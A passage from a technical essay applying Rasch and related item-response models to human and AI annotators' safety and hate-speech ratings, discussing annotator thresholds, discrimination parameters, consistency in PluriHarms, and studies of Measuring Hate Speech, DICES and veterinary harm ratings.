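None of the figures for plain averages hold if prompts aren't assigned to annotators at random, such as when annotators choose their own tasks or a company sends each month's prompts to a different team. A stricter team would then make its whole batch look more harmful, however many labels it gave. Even a small set of reference prompts in every batch is then worth paying for, because it is the only part of the data that can show the difference between the teams.

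## Should annotators or prompts be allowed to differ in discrimination?

In the Rasch model, one extra logit of harmfulness multiplies every annotator's odds of flagging a prompt by the same factor. Real annotators probably differ in this respect. One may flag almost everything above a certain level of harm and almost nothing below it, while another's answers follow harmfulness only loosely. The two-parameter model, which Allan Birnbaum published in 1968, allows for this by adding a discrimination, a:

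logit P(flag) = a × (h − t)

If a prompt lies one logit above an annotator's threshold, the annotator flags it 88% of the time with discrimination a = 2, 73% with a = 1 and 62% with a = 0.5. With a = 0, the chance is 50% however harmful the prompt is. If a can vary, the analyst has to fix the unit of the scale as well as its zero point, for instance by setting the average discrimination to 1.

The two-parameter model is named only for the parameters of a test question, which are its difficulty and its discrimination. Wright (1992), in *IRT in the 1990s*, objected that the Rasch model also has two parameters, one for the person and one for the question. With safety labels, the analyst also has to decide whether discrimination belongs to the annotator or to the prompt, and that choice determines whether all annotators still rank the prompts in the same order.

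### A discrimination for each annotator

If each annotator has their own discrimination, the sufficient statistic for a prompt's harmfulness is a weighted sum of its flags instead of a simple count. This sum captures all the information in the table about the prompt's harmfulness. Each flag is weighted by the discrimination of the annotator who gave it, so a flag from someone with a = 2 counts four times as much as one from someone with a = 0.5.

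Suppose half of 100 annotators have discrimination a = 2 and the other half have a = 0.5. One prompt gets 35 flags from the more consistent half (a = 2) and 25 from the other half, for 60 flags and a total of 82.5 when each flag is weighted by its annotator's a. Another prompt gets 30 and 33, for 63 flags but a weighted total of only 76.5. The model estimates that the prompt with fewer flags is more harmful, even though every annotator labeled both prompts.

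Such reversals only correct for chance, though, because as long as every discrimination is positive, each annotator is more likely to flag the more harmful of two prompts, and that prompt gets more flags on average. For a borderline prompt and the panel above, we calculate that weighting the flags reduces the standard error from 0.16 logits to 0.14, the same gain in precision as from 36% more annotators. That assumes we know the discriminations. If we estimated them from 150 prompts whose harmfulness had a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, a typical annotator's discrimination would have a standard error of about 0.18.

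Annotators get more weight when their answers agree with the scale, but the scale is estimated from the annotators' own answers. If 80 annotators share one idea of harm and 20 share a different one, the 80 will largely determine the scale. The 20 may get discriminations near zero, so that their flags hardly count, or even negative ones, so that their flags count as evidence that a prompt is harmless. A low weight can therefore be a sign of a second dimension of harm. To tell this apart from carelessness, an analyst can check whether the annotators with low weights agree with one another, since careless annotators would have no reason to.

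### A discrimination for each prompt

If each prompt has its own discrimination, the annotator's threshold no longer cancels when two prompts are compared, so their order can depend on who judges them. This can happen, for example, when prompt A has harmfulness h = 0.5 and discrimination a = 2, while prompt B has h = 0 and a = 0.5.

| | Annotator with t = 0 | Annotator with t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A (h = 0.5, a = 2) | 73% | 5% |
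| Prompt B (h = 0, a = 0.5) | 50% | 27% |

If we plot the chance of a flag against the annotator's threshold, the curves for A and B cross at 0.67, where annotators flag each prompt 42% of the time. Annotators with lower thresholds are more likely to flag A, and those with higher thresholds are more likely to flag B.

Prompt B might contain a slang term that only some annotators recognise. An annotator's general threshold would then have little to do with whether they flag the prompt. The model estimates a prompt's discrimination from the number of flags it received and the sum of the thresholds of the annotators who flagged it. If many of the flags come from annotators with high thresholds, the estimate is low.

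A panel of 100 annotators can estimate a prompt's discrimination only roughly. If the annotators' thresholds have a standard deviation of 1 logit, the standard error for a typical borderline prompt is about 0.26. A prompt whose true discrimination is 1 could easily come out between 0.5 and 1.5, so some prompts' curves would seem to cross by chance. PluriHarms and DICES-350 are better suited to estimating a discrimination for each annotator, which researchers have done with DICES.

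### Change the model or question the data?

Psychometricians have argued for decades about whether to add discrimination parameters. Ronald Hambleton defended models with two or three parameters in a 1992 debate with Wright. *Hambleton's 9 Theses* traces these models to the 1940s, when researchers were looking for measures of people and questions that didn't depend on the sample. Both sides therefore wanted comparisons that hold for any group of people, but they disagreed about what to do when the data don't allow them.

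Supporters of the larger models think a model should describe the answers well and be useful. *3PL, Rasch, Quality-Control and Science* discusses an educational assessment for which Bergan compared models with one, two and three parameters. Bergan preferred the three-parameter model, which also allows for guessing, because it fitted significantly better. The article accepts that this settles which model describes the data best, but holds that measurement requires more than description.

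Followers of Rasch prefer to question the data rather than let discriminations differ. With unequal discriminations, they would lose specific objectivity and the use of total scores as sufficient statistics, which *An Evaluation of Overall Goodness-of-Fit Tests for the Rasch Model* lists among the model's unique properties. Wright (1995), in *3PL IRT or Rasch?*, adds that extra parameters obscure the order of the questions, and therefore the definition of what the test measures. Wright would rather remove suspicious answers. If someone seems to have guessed a hard question correctly, the analyst can treat it as a question that person never saw.

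Stemler and Naples argue in *Rasch Measurement v. Item Response Theory* that a model that lets discrimination differ, so that its curves can cross, uses more of the information in the answers, but its scale may no longer mean the same thing for everyone.

For annotators, the two approaches differ less than the dispute suggests. Removing an annotator who fits badly gives their flags a weight of zero, and the two-parameter model gives them a weight close to zero. Removal is more visible, because the analyst has to decide on it and report it, whereas the software estimates the weights without anyone having to justify them. Wright's own compromise also keeps the decision visible. In *Rasch Dichotomous Model vs Birnbaum 3-PL Three-Parameter Logistic Model* (1992), he accepts unequal weights if the analyst sets them in advance and then checks the fit. A company could, for example, count a trained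 reviewer's flag twice.

Prompts should be allowed to differ in discrimination, so that their curves can cross, if the goal is to predict whether a particular user will object to a prompt and this improves the predictions. Anyone who wants to publish one ranking of prompts needs to know whether a single ranking exists. The Rasch model always produces a ranking, so fitting it alone can hide crossings. It seems best to fit both the Rasch model and one that lets discrimination vary, and to report the pairs of prompts whose curves clearly cross within the range of thresholds on the panel.

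### Models that assume a true label

Machine-learning researchers usually handle unreliable annotators with a different kind of model, in which every item has a true class and annotators make errors in reporting it. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed one for medical records, where several doctors had taken the same patient's history and nobody knew the true answers. The model estimates how common each class is and, for each true class, how often each annotator gives each answer.

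Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example that we can restate in terms of harm. Suppose 20% of prompts are truly harmful, and three annotators have these flag rates:

| | Flags truly harmful prompts | Flags truly safe prompts | Answer for this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 75% | 40% | Harmful |
| Annotator 2 | 65% | 30% | Harmful |
| Annotator 3 | 90% | 20% | Safe |

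If the prompt is harmful, the probability of these three answers is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10. If it is safe, the probability is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80. Multiplying these by 0.2 and 0.8, the shares of harmful and safe prompts, gives 0.00975 and 0.0768. The chance that the prompt is harmful is only 11%, although two of the three annotators flagged it. Even if half of all prompts were harmful, the chance would be 34%.

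The Dawid–Skene model distinguishes bias from noise. Someone who flags 90% of prompts whether or not they are harmful provides no information, and the model gives their answers no weight. A reluctant annotator who flags 40% of harmful prompts and 2% of safe ones misses most harmful prompts, but each of their flags is strong evidence of harm, since they are 20 times as likely to flag a harmful prompt as a safe one. The Rasch model, by contrast, counts that person's flag the same as anyone else's when every annotator labels every prompt.

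The Dawid–Skene model has no degrees of harm. In the model, an annotator is equally likely to flag every prompt in the "harmful" class, whether it is a borderline question or a request for a guide to smuggling guns. *Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) presents GLAD, a model that also accounts for how easy each item is to label. The log-odds of a correct label equal the annotator's expertise times the item's easiness. Expertise can be negative, in which case the model reverses that annotator's labels.

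In a test of GLAD, 20 annotators sorted 160 photographs of smiles into smiles of enjoyment and merely social ones. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts for 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for the majority vote. Adding simulated annotators who tended to give the opposite of the true label steeply reduced the majority vote's accuracy, while GLAD detected these annotators and flipped their answers.

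Whitehill and colleagues describe GLAD as a version of the Rasch and Birnbaum models for tests whose correct answers are unknown. The connection is easy to see if we give truly harmful prompts a positive h, give truly safe ones a negative h and let the size of h stand for easiness. GLAD's equation then becomes

logit P(flag) = a × h

GLAD is the two-parameter model with a discrimination for each annotator and every threshold set to zero, so it leaves out exactly the difference between annotators that the Rasch model estimates. If half of all prompts were harmful, the reluctant annotator above would be right 69% of the time, and GLAD would model this person as a mediocre judge instead of a consistent one with a high threshold.

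Both models suit tasks with a correct answer, such as deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence. A borderline prompt about private gun sales may have no true class. If it has none, the "error rates" partly measure how far each annotator's threshold is from the rest of the panel's.

### Responsiveness without a common scale

Mishra and colleagues assume that each annotator perceives severity in their own way, and ask how well the annotator's scores correspond to a yes/no reference for whether an item is unsafe. They object to models such as graded response because these force all annotators' perceptions onto one calibrated scale and treat the remaining differences as misfit.

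They measure this in two ways. Weighted recall area is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Monotonic precision area measures whether items are more likely to be unsafe at each higher score on the rater's scale. For every score, it takes the share of items with that score that are unsafe according to the reference, adds the increases over lower scores and subtracts any reversals. If the shares for scores 0 to 4 are 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the result is 0.60 out of 1. If the shares for scores 2 and 3 are swapped, it falls to 0.50.

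The team applied both measures to two datasets with scores from 0 to 4. One contained AI-generated images, rated by a diverse crowd and by experts who followed written guidelines. The other contained 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity. The team compared groups defined by three traits at once, such as ethnicity, age and gender.

When the experts' judgements of the images were the reference, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest monotonic precision but similar weighted recall to other groups. They distinguished unsafe from safe images about as well as others did, but their higher scores corresponded less closely to the experts' judgements. When the rest of the crowd was the reference, groups of Black raters had the lowest values on both measures, although they had not stood out in this way against the experts. The researchers suggest that the guidelines may have covered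 harms to historically marginalised groups better than the crowd's collective judgement did.

A low value therefore means that a rater matches a reference poorly, and either could be wrong. The same is true of a low discrimination in a two-parameter model, where the reference is the scale fitted to the panel's answers.

For the comments, groups to whom religion was important had lower monotonic precision, and groups aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined values. The discriminations from a graded response model had a correlation above 0.7 with weighted recall but below 0.1 with monotonic precision. A single discrimination per group therefore did not measure whether each step on the scale was meaningful.

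Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups with low values, but they recommend choosing the most responsive raters within every group. This keeps all groups in the panel but favours members who agree most with the reference, so it could leave out people whose views differ from it.

### Noise or a high threshold in PluriHarms?

An annotator who gives low harm ratings may have a high threshold or may be answering carelessly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used PluriHarms to argue that many safety ratings don't express a stable opinion. They found seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings among the 150, and in 673 cases one annotator had rated both prompts in a pair. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 36% of these cases.

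Some of these differences are reasonable, since four of the pairs differ in a way that could affect harm, such as the age of the children in a question about gaining their trust. The researchers judged that the other three pairs make the same request in different words. Of the 281 cases from these pairs, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

| Topic of the pair | Annotators | Average ratings | Share differing by more than 30 points |
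|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The app prompts are the clearest evidence of inconsistency. Their averages are almost the same, yet more than a fifth of annotators rated them very differently, including one who gave 93 and 12. The reactor prompts are less clear evidence, because the whole panel rated one version about 15 points higher, which a Rasch model would treat as a real difference in harmfulness. Ratings of the Goldman Sachs prompts were too close to the bottom of the slider to leave much room for large differences.

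Inconsistency of this kind doesn't by itself contradict a Rasch model, which assumes random error. If two prompts are exactly at an annotator's threshold, the model predicts that the annotator will flag exactly one of them half the time. It would be a bigger problem if inconsistent annotators also differed systematically in how harmful they found the prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues report such a difference, using another measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels all three agreed on. For each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts, they divided the variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme by the variance expected in random sets of that annotator's ratings. A ratio well below 1 counts as consistent. Annotators below the median ratio gave ratings 13.19 points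 higher on average than those above it. The correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65.

The team concludes that inconsistency goes with more permissive judgements. If so, some of this inconsistency would appear as a high threshold in a Rasch model. Random answering pulls an annotator's flagging rate towards 50%, so it can make the threshold look higher or lower. If two annotators answer at random 30% of the time, one who would otherwise flag 70% of prompts flags 64%, which looks like a higher threshold, and one who would otherwise flag 30% flags 36%, which looks like a lower one.

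Random answering alone is therefore unlikely to explain a 13-point gap. Even if the consistent annotators' average rating were 70, about two thirds of the other group's ratings would have to be random slider positions to produce that gap. Few people who answered like that would have passed all three attention checks.

The two-parameter model can give a noisy annotator a low discrimination (a), but the annotator's threshold then becomes hard to interpret. If an annotator flags 36% of a set of equally harmful prompts, their threshold is 0.6 logits above the prompts' harmfulness when a = 1, but 2.3 logits above it when a = 0.25. A nearly random annotator can therefore appear to have an extremely high threshold. For annotators with low discriminations, comparing predicted flag rates is safer than comparing thresholds.

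The correlation may also be partly an artefact of the ratio. A theme can include both mild and serious prompts, so an annotator who rates a mild one 5 and a serious one 95 has a large variance within the theme and looks inconsistent. An annotator who rates both prompts 90 looks consistent and has a higher average.

The upper end of the slider can produce the same pattern. Suppose two annotators have the same opinions and make no random errors, but one would rate everything 30 points higher. The lower rater gives five prompts in a theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five other prompts 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The higher rater would give the theme ratings from 80 to 120, but the slider stops at 100, so the ratings are 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The variance within the theme divided by the variance of all ten ratings is 0.27 for the lower rater and 0.12 for the higher one, who looks more than twice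 as consistent. Dividing by each person's own variance therefore doesn't remove this ceiling effect.

The bottom of the slider has the opposite effect in themes with mostly harmless prompts, so the ceiling could explain the correlation only if it mattered more. That is plausible because the themes are categories of harm. Li and colleagues found that annotators disagreed more about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8, which would fit a panel where some people were already near 100 on fairly harmful prompts and others were well below it. An analyst could test this by simulating annotators who have equal random error and differ only in their thresholds. If the simulated correlation came close to −0.65, there would be no need to assume that reluctant annotators are less consistent.

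In the paper's detailed results, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority label of 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), fewer than the 18.6% the paper claims. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted ratings against a cut-off of 50. They compared draws from the whole panel with draws from only the more consistent half, which changed the 17 labels, and from only the less consistent half, which changed 11. Only the two counts together, 28 prompts, come close to 18.6%.

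Some labels would change with any split of the panel. If flag rates were spread evenly between 20% and 90%, we calculate that a random half's majority would differ from the full panel's on eight or nine prompts. The 17 changes are about twice that number, which is unsurprising because the more consistent half also gives higher ratings. Filtering by this ratio would mostly remove people who are reluctant to call things harmful, whether or not they are careless.

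Excluding annotators who seem likely to be inconsistent wouldn't work either, because age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues also doubt that a better noise model would be enough. A person with no opinion and a person whose opinion depends on the wording can both get a low discrimination, although only the second person's answers contain information about harm.

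Repeating prompts would test this more directly, because someone with a high threshold should give a prompt a similarly low rating both times, while someone who answers at random usually would not. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per annotator, with at least 20 other items in between. This would add 10% to 13% more ratings to a study like PluriHarms.

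## What have fitted models found in hate-speech and safety ratings?

In August and September 2019, Kennedy and colleagues paid 11,143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk $7 each to label the 50,070 comments of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which came from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They estimated that less than 1% of online comments are hate speech, so they favoured comments that an earlier model had predicted to be very hateful or very supportive. The corpus therefore can't show how common hate speech is, but its comments cover most of the scale.

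Annotators first judged each comment's sentiment and marked any identity groups it was about, such as a religion or a nationality. If they marked none, the form skipped most of the remaining questions. Otherwise they answered questions such as whether the comment insulted the group, dehumanised it or called for violence against it. Nine of the ten questions had five possible answers, and the tenth, whether the comment was hate speech, could be answered yes, no or unclear.

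### The scale behind Measuring Hate Speech

Kennedy and colleagues fitted a many-facet model with a position for each comment, a threshold for each annotator, and a difficulty and separate steps for each question. The difficulties below come from the 2020 version of their analysis. The last column shows how many answer options were left after some were merged, in the version Sachdeva and Boudol used later.

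| Question | Difficulty (logits) | Answers after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −2.62 | 5 |
| Respect | −2.26 | 5 |
| Attacking or defending | −1.10 | 4 |
| Insult | −0.94 | 4 |
| Inferior or superior status | −0.51 | 2 |
| Dehumanising | 0.61 | 2 |
| Humiliating | 0.63 | 3 |
| Hate speech | 0.86 | 2 |
| Call for violence | 2.22 | 2 |
| Call for genocide | 3.11 | 2 |

The order matches what the team expected. A comment can be disrespectful without being especially hateful, while few comments get a high rating on the genocide question. Infit was between 0.85 and 1.10 for every question and outfit between 0.89 and 1.19, well within the usual limits. This is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because the team fitted it four times, removing more low-quality annotators and merging answers along the way.

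The amount of merging also changed over time. One annotator's total for a comment could range from 0 to 38 with all the original answers. The maximum was 32 in the 2020 analysis and is 21 with the answers in the table. Annotators apparently couldn't reliably distinguish between answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree" that a comment calls for genocide. When a question has only two answers left, its position depends on where the researchers split the original answers, so the exact distances between questions in the table mean less than their order.

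The comments' scores had a reliability of 0.94 and a standard deviation of about 2.1 logits, from which we calculate a typical standard error of about half a logit. The true error is probably larger, because the model treats one annotator's ten answers about a comment as independent evidence. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the scale can distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness, fewer than the eight in their theory.

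The team had chosen reference comments as examples of each level. Average scores for these comments rose from level to level as expected, but hostile comments scored almost as high as dehumanising ones, and threats of violence almost as high as calls for genocide. In the examples Kennedy and colleagues print, a genocidal comment scores 2.69 and a violent one 2.55. Their example of counterspeech, which argues against hate, scores −0.82, while a merely friendly comment from a bisexual person scores −2.99. The 2020 version nevertheless placed counterspeech at the least hateful end of the scale, beyond supportive speech, but the revised version swaps the two.

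### Thresholds and exclusions

The annotators' thresholds also had a reliability of 0.94, so their true standard deviation was about four times the typical error in estimating one. The team shows the spread only in a graph, but we can estimate it roughly. A typical annotator marked an identity group in 19 of 26 comments and so gave about 190 answers. If each answer were as informative as a yes/no answer to a borderline prompt, the standard error of a threshold would be about 0.15 logits and the true standard deviation about 0.6 logits.

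This spread describes only the annotators who remained after screening. The team removed people whose infit was above 1.9 or below 0.37. It also removed people who marked an identity group in fewer than 20% of their comments, because at least 23% of the comments in every batch were known to contain one. Many people in this second group had marked only one comment out of 26, presumably because marking no group let them skip questions. These two rules removed 24% of the annotators. Further rules on things such as speed, location and skipped demographic questions left 7,619 of the original 11,143.

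One of the further rules excluded people with extreme thresholds. Like the exclusions in DICES-350, it may have removed honest annotators. It also means that the original annotators differed at least as much as the published spread shows.

### Does the scale improve on a vote?

Kennedy and colleagues compared the model's scores with annotators' agreement on the single hate-speech question. The two correlated at 0.60, so agreement explained 36% of the variance in the scores. However, the scores draw on ten questions, so this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of correcting for annotators' thresholds from the benefit of asking more questions. Comparing the scores with a plain average of all ten answers would be fairer.

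The scores reflect something in the comments themselves, since a version of the language model RoBERTa given only the text predicted the scores of new comments with a correlation of 0.84. The toxicity score from Google's Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool, reached 0.66, though Google did not build it to measure this scale. Accurate prediction doesn't show that the scores measure hate correctly, because a model trained on a panel's ratings will also learn the panel's systematic errors.

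### When a comment targets the annotator's own group

A model with a single threshold per annotator assumes that each annotator judges comments about every group by the same standard. Psychometricians call it differential rater functioning when an annotator applies a different threshold to one kind of content than to the rest. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) looked for it in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*.

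They first fitted the model separately to 19,686 annotations of comments targeting Black people and 7,333 annotations of comments targeting White people, keeping the questions' difficulties fixed. This gave two thresholds for each of the 4,276 annotators who rated both kinds of comment. Compared with their thresholds for comments targeting White people, the median Black annotator's threshold for comments targeting Black people was 0.35 logits lower, and the median White annotator's was 0.03 logits higher.

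When the target was Black, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were 1.42 times as high for Black annotators and 0.97 times as high for White annotators. For a Black annotator with a 50% chance of giving the more hateful answer, the change in target would raise the chance to 59%. This effect of 0.35 logits is modest for one answer, but it is more than half of our rough estimate for the standard deviation of all thresholds.

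White annotators were the majority, so the scale mostly reflects their judgements. A median near zero is therefore roughly what we would expect for them, and it doesn't show that they are neutral.

The results for individuals are much less certain. Annotators made fewer than two annotations each, on average, of comments targeting White people (7,333 in total), so one unusual comment could make someone's two thresholds look very different. When Sachdeva and colleagues instead fitted one model with an adjustment for each annotator and target, most of the adjustments were not statistically significant. The individual differences from the two methods correlated at 0.77.

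Liberal, non-religious, female and queer annotators also flagged comments about Black people more readily than conservative, Christian, male and straight annotators did. Income and education made no significant difference. Being Black correlated only weakly with the other traits, so race alone does not explain these patterns.

A third model covered eight racial groups of annotators and the same eight groups of targets, with one adjustment for each of the 64 combinations. In most groups, annotators more readily saw hate in comments about their own group. The effect was significant for White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators, but not for Latinx annotators, despite plenty of data on them. Most adjustments for other combinations were small and not significant.

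The White result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier median near zero, because the first analysis compared two kinds of comment within each annotator, while the third compared groups of annotators across many kinds of target. A small effect can also be statistically significant in a group this large.

A standard agreement statistic would have missed all this. Black annotators agreed with one another about as much as White annotators did, but that doesn't measure whether the two groups agreed with each other. One weakness of the analysis is that annotators also decided whom each comment targeted, and they agreed only moderately. The comment's author is also usually unknown, so a group member's use of a reclaimed slur may have counted as an attack.

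### Nine AI models on the human scale

In August 2026, Sachdeva and Boudol used the same ten questions to study AI models as annotators. The nine models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Each rated the 70 reference comments and another 5,990 comments for which at least three quarters of the human annotators agreed on the target.

With the reference comments and questions fixed at their human positions, all nine models had lower thresholds than the median human, so they flagged more readily. Across a larger set of 33 models, thresholds correlated at 0.52 with a general index of AI capability, so more capable models tended to flag less readily. Among the nine, that would bring a model closer to the median human. The correlation doesn't show whether the cause is better judgement or a change in how companies train their models.

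The team also built a scale from the AI ratings alone. Its ranking of the comments had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the human ranking. That is high, since the human scores have a reliability of 0.94 and even a perfect measure of hatefulness would correlate only about 0.97 with them. But the comments range from friendly remarks to calls for murder, and such a varied set is easier to rank than a set of borderline prompts. The result therefore doesn't show that AI models could reproduce the human ranking of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms.

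The spacing between questions also differed on the two scales. The milder questions, such as respect and insult, had similar spacing on both, but dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much higher on the AI scale, and the question that simply asked about hate speech was lower. From the comments with the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that the models took the gravest questions more literally than people did but used the label "hate speech" more broadly.

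A model can therefore be stricter than people on some questions and more lenient on others. Of 90 adjustments for specific model-question pairs, 30 were significant. Replacing the ten questions with a single one about hate speech would exaggerate how readily the models flag content.

The models' steps were in order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attacking or defending. Insult and status each had one step out of order. On the three most serious questions (dehumanisation, violence and genocide), the steps had no consistent order, so the answers between the extremes were rarely useful. The models still agreed well on violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), because raters can agree closely on a question while all of them ignore some of its answers.

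Reversing the order of the questions raised most models' thresholds. The change was significant for the four least capable models and cut their odds of giving a more hateful answer by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. This is a shift of about 0.3 to 0.6 logits, as large as our estimate of the standard deviation among people. An AI model's threshold therefore depends partly on the prompt used to collect the ratings, and a threshold estimated under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

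Sachdeva and Boudol gave each of nine models a separate adjustment for each of 14 target groups. Of the 126 adjustments, 82 were significant, whereas chance alone would produce only about 13 even at a lenient 10% level. All nine models were more likely to label comments about Muslims hateful than expected from their general thresholds. Most were also more likely to do so for comments about Jewish people, but the models were generally less likely to do so for comments about gay people. The more capable models generally had higher thresholds than expected for comments about Black people, and the less capable ones had lower thresholds.

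These adjustments measure how far the models depart from the human scale, which comes from one American panel's ratings. If that panel underestimated the hatefulness of comments about Muslims, a model that rated them correctly would appear to have overrated them. The Rasch fit can show where the models and the panel disagree, but someone has to read the comments to find out which is right.

### Potential harm in veterinary answers

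The VetScore study applies a Rasch model to safety ratings outside hate speech. Kartáč and colleagues had six language models answer 67 questions based on real queries from vets, and split a sample of the answers into 4,068 claims. Three veterinary students or practitioners, including at least one practitioner with three or more years of experience, rated how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm).

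Krippendorff's alpha was 0.467, lower than the 0.623 the same experts reached when judging whether a quoted source supported the claim. In the many-facet model, one student had a step out of order, and one practitioner stood out and agreed poorly with several colleagues.

Kartáč and colleagues attribute the low agreement to differences in annotators' steps rather than to inconsistent rating. The estimated steps only partly support this, because the model assigns steps to every annotator, even an inconsistent one, so the differences could also come from careless answers. Fit statistics and repeated ratings of the same claims would be better evidence of consistency.

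The researchers used the model to set cut-offs for identifying claims that an average annotator would rate 4 or higher at least half the time. A claim that just meets this standard has an expected score of 3.43, because an annotator who hesitates between 3 and 4 sometimes also gives a 2 or a 5. The researchers therefore used 3.43 as the cut-off for the combined human scores and 4 for single ratings from AI models. A cut-off of 4 for both would have missed some claims that half of the annotators would call dangerous.

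The best AI model's ratings of potential harm had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the combined human scores. People mostly gave ratings from 2 to 4, the middle of the scale, while the AI models' most common rating was 4. As in the hate-speech study, the AI models' ratings followed roughly the same order as the human ratings but were higher overall.

### A close relative of the Rasch model for DICES

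The DICES conversations have had a similar analysis under a different name. Homan and colleagues fitted what statisticians call a Bayesian multilevel model to 101,286 overall labels from 252 raters in the United States and India. The labels cover 1,340 conversations, including the 350 in DICES-350. The simplest version has one intercept per conversation and one per rater. With "safe" coded as 0, "unsure" as 1 and "unsafe" as 2, we can write it in the notation used here:

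probit P(k or higher) = h − t − c_k

This is a cumulative probit model, which uses the normal curve where a Rasch model uses the logistic curve. A conversation's intercept is its harmfulness h, and a rater's intercept is the threshold t with its sign reversed. As in a Rasch model, t is subtracted from h and every rater has the same discrimination. With two possible answers and a logistic curve, this would be a Rasch model with the Bayesian estimation described earlier.

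The threshold doesn't cancel exactly in a probit model, but this matters mostly in theory. Multiplying probit units by about 1.7 gives approximate logits.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation (probit units) | Approximate logits | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 0.89 | 1.5 | 32% |
| Raters | 0.85 | 1.4 | 28% |
| Everything else | 1 (fixed by the model) | 1.7 | 40% |

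The paper prints the first two standard deviations as 2.44 and 2.33. These appear to be exponentiated, so the table gives their logarithms. The conditional R² calculated from the logarithms (the share of variance that conversations and raters explain together) is 0.60, close to the paper's 0.588, which supports the conversion.

Raters therefore differed almost as much as conversations did. We calculate that an average rater had a 17% chance of calling an average conversation unsafe. The chance was 45% for a rater whose threshold was one standard deviation lower and 4% for one whose threshold was one standard deviation higher. With only a few raters per conversation, a label could easily depend more on who the raters were than on the conversation.

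However, the figures come from raters in two countries who worked in three phases with different recruitment, and all the conversations were attempts to provoke a chatbot. Raters' thresholds might vary less in DICES-350 alone, where everyone lived in the United States. The conversations would differ more if the set included ordinary, harmless ones.

The remaining 40% is a mix of rater inconsistency and real disagreement about particular conversations, such as the lynching-tree exchange. The model can't separate the two because raters almost never judged the same conversation twice.

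### Do raters respond equally to greater harm?

Experts had rated the degree of harm in 656 of the conversations as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme. Homan and colleagues added this rating and the annotators' demographic traits to the model, then let the rating's effect vary by annotator. This is close to giving each annotator their own discrimination parameter, except that the experts' four categories define part of the scale.

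The paper compares the models by expected log predictive density, the sum of the log probabilities that a model would give to new ratings. Higher is better. Letting raters differ in their response improved it by about 39, from −26,553.5 to −26,514.2. The paper lists no standard error for the difference, so chance could explain some of it. Spread over tens of thousands of ratings, the gain raises the probability the model gives to a typical rating by only about 0.1%.

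Raters nonetheless differed noticeably in how strongly they responded to harm. The estimated response averaged 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.16 across raters, after taking logarithms as before. A rater one standard deviation above the average therefore responded about a third more strongly than average. Nearly all raters responded in the same direction, so a model with equal discrimination is a reasonable approximation for these data, though not exact.

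Demographic traits explained little of this. Letting the effects of gender, age, education and degree of harm vary by race or ethnicity improved the predictive density by only 4 to 6. The clearest difference was among Indigenous raters. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while the chance for White raters rose by 11 percentage points. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so a few individuals could have produced much of this difference.

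The experts' categories are also a doubtful standard. We calculate from the published coefficients that White men with a college degree had a 7% chance of calling a benign conversation unsafe, compared with 20% for debatable conversations, 22% for moderate ones and 18% for extreme ones. These raters hardly distinguished among the last three categories. They may have overlooked serious harm, or the experts may have meant something by "extreme" that the safety questions didn't capture.

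### PluriHarms

Nobody seems to have published a Rasch fit to PluriHarms. The nearest published work is the linear models of Li and colleagues. Without such a fit, three things remain unknown: how much thresholds vary across that panel, how well the model fits individual annotators, and how many prompts have curves that cross. The individual ratings are public, so an analyst could estimate all three without collecting new data.

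## What does it cost when ratings are not independent?

A Rasch model calculates the probability of a set of answers by multiplying the probabilities of the individual answers. For one prompt with harmfulness h and n annotators with thresholds t₁ to tₙ,

P(x₁, …, xₙ | h, t₁, …, tₙ) = P(x₁ | h, t₁) × … × P(xₙ | h, tₙ)

where each x is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. Statisticians say that the likelihood factorises, which is the exact meaning of local independence. If one annotator's flag makes another's more likely even after we account for h and the thresholds, the multiplication counts some of the evidence more than once. In a complete design the prompts keep their order, but their standard errors come out too small.

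*Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) gives an example from health questionnaires. Anyone who can walk several miles can also walk one mile, so after a "yes" to the harder question, the answer to the easier one adds no information.

### How ratings become linked

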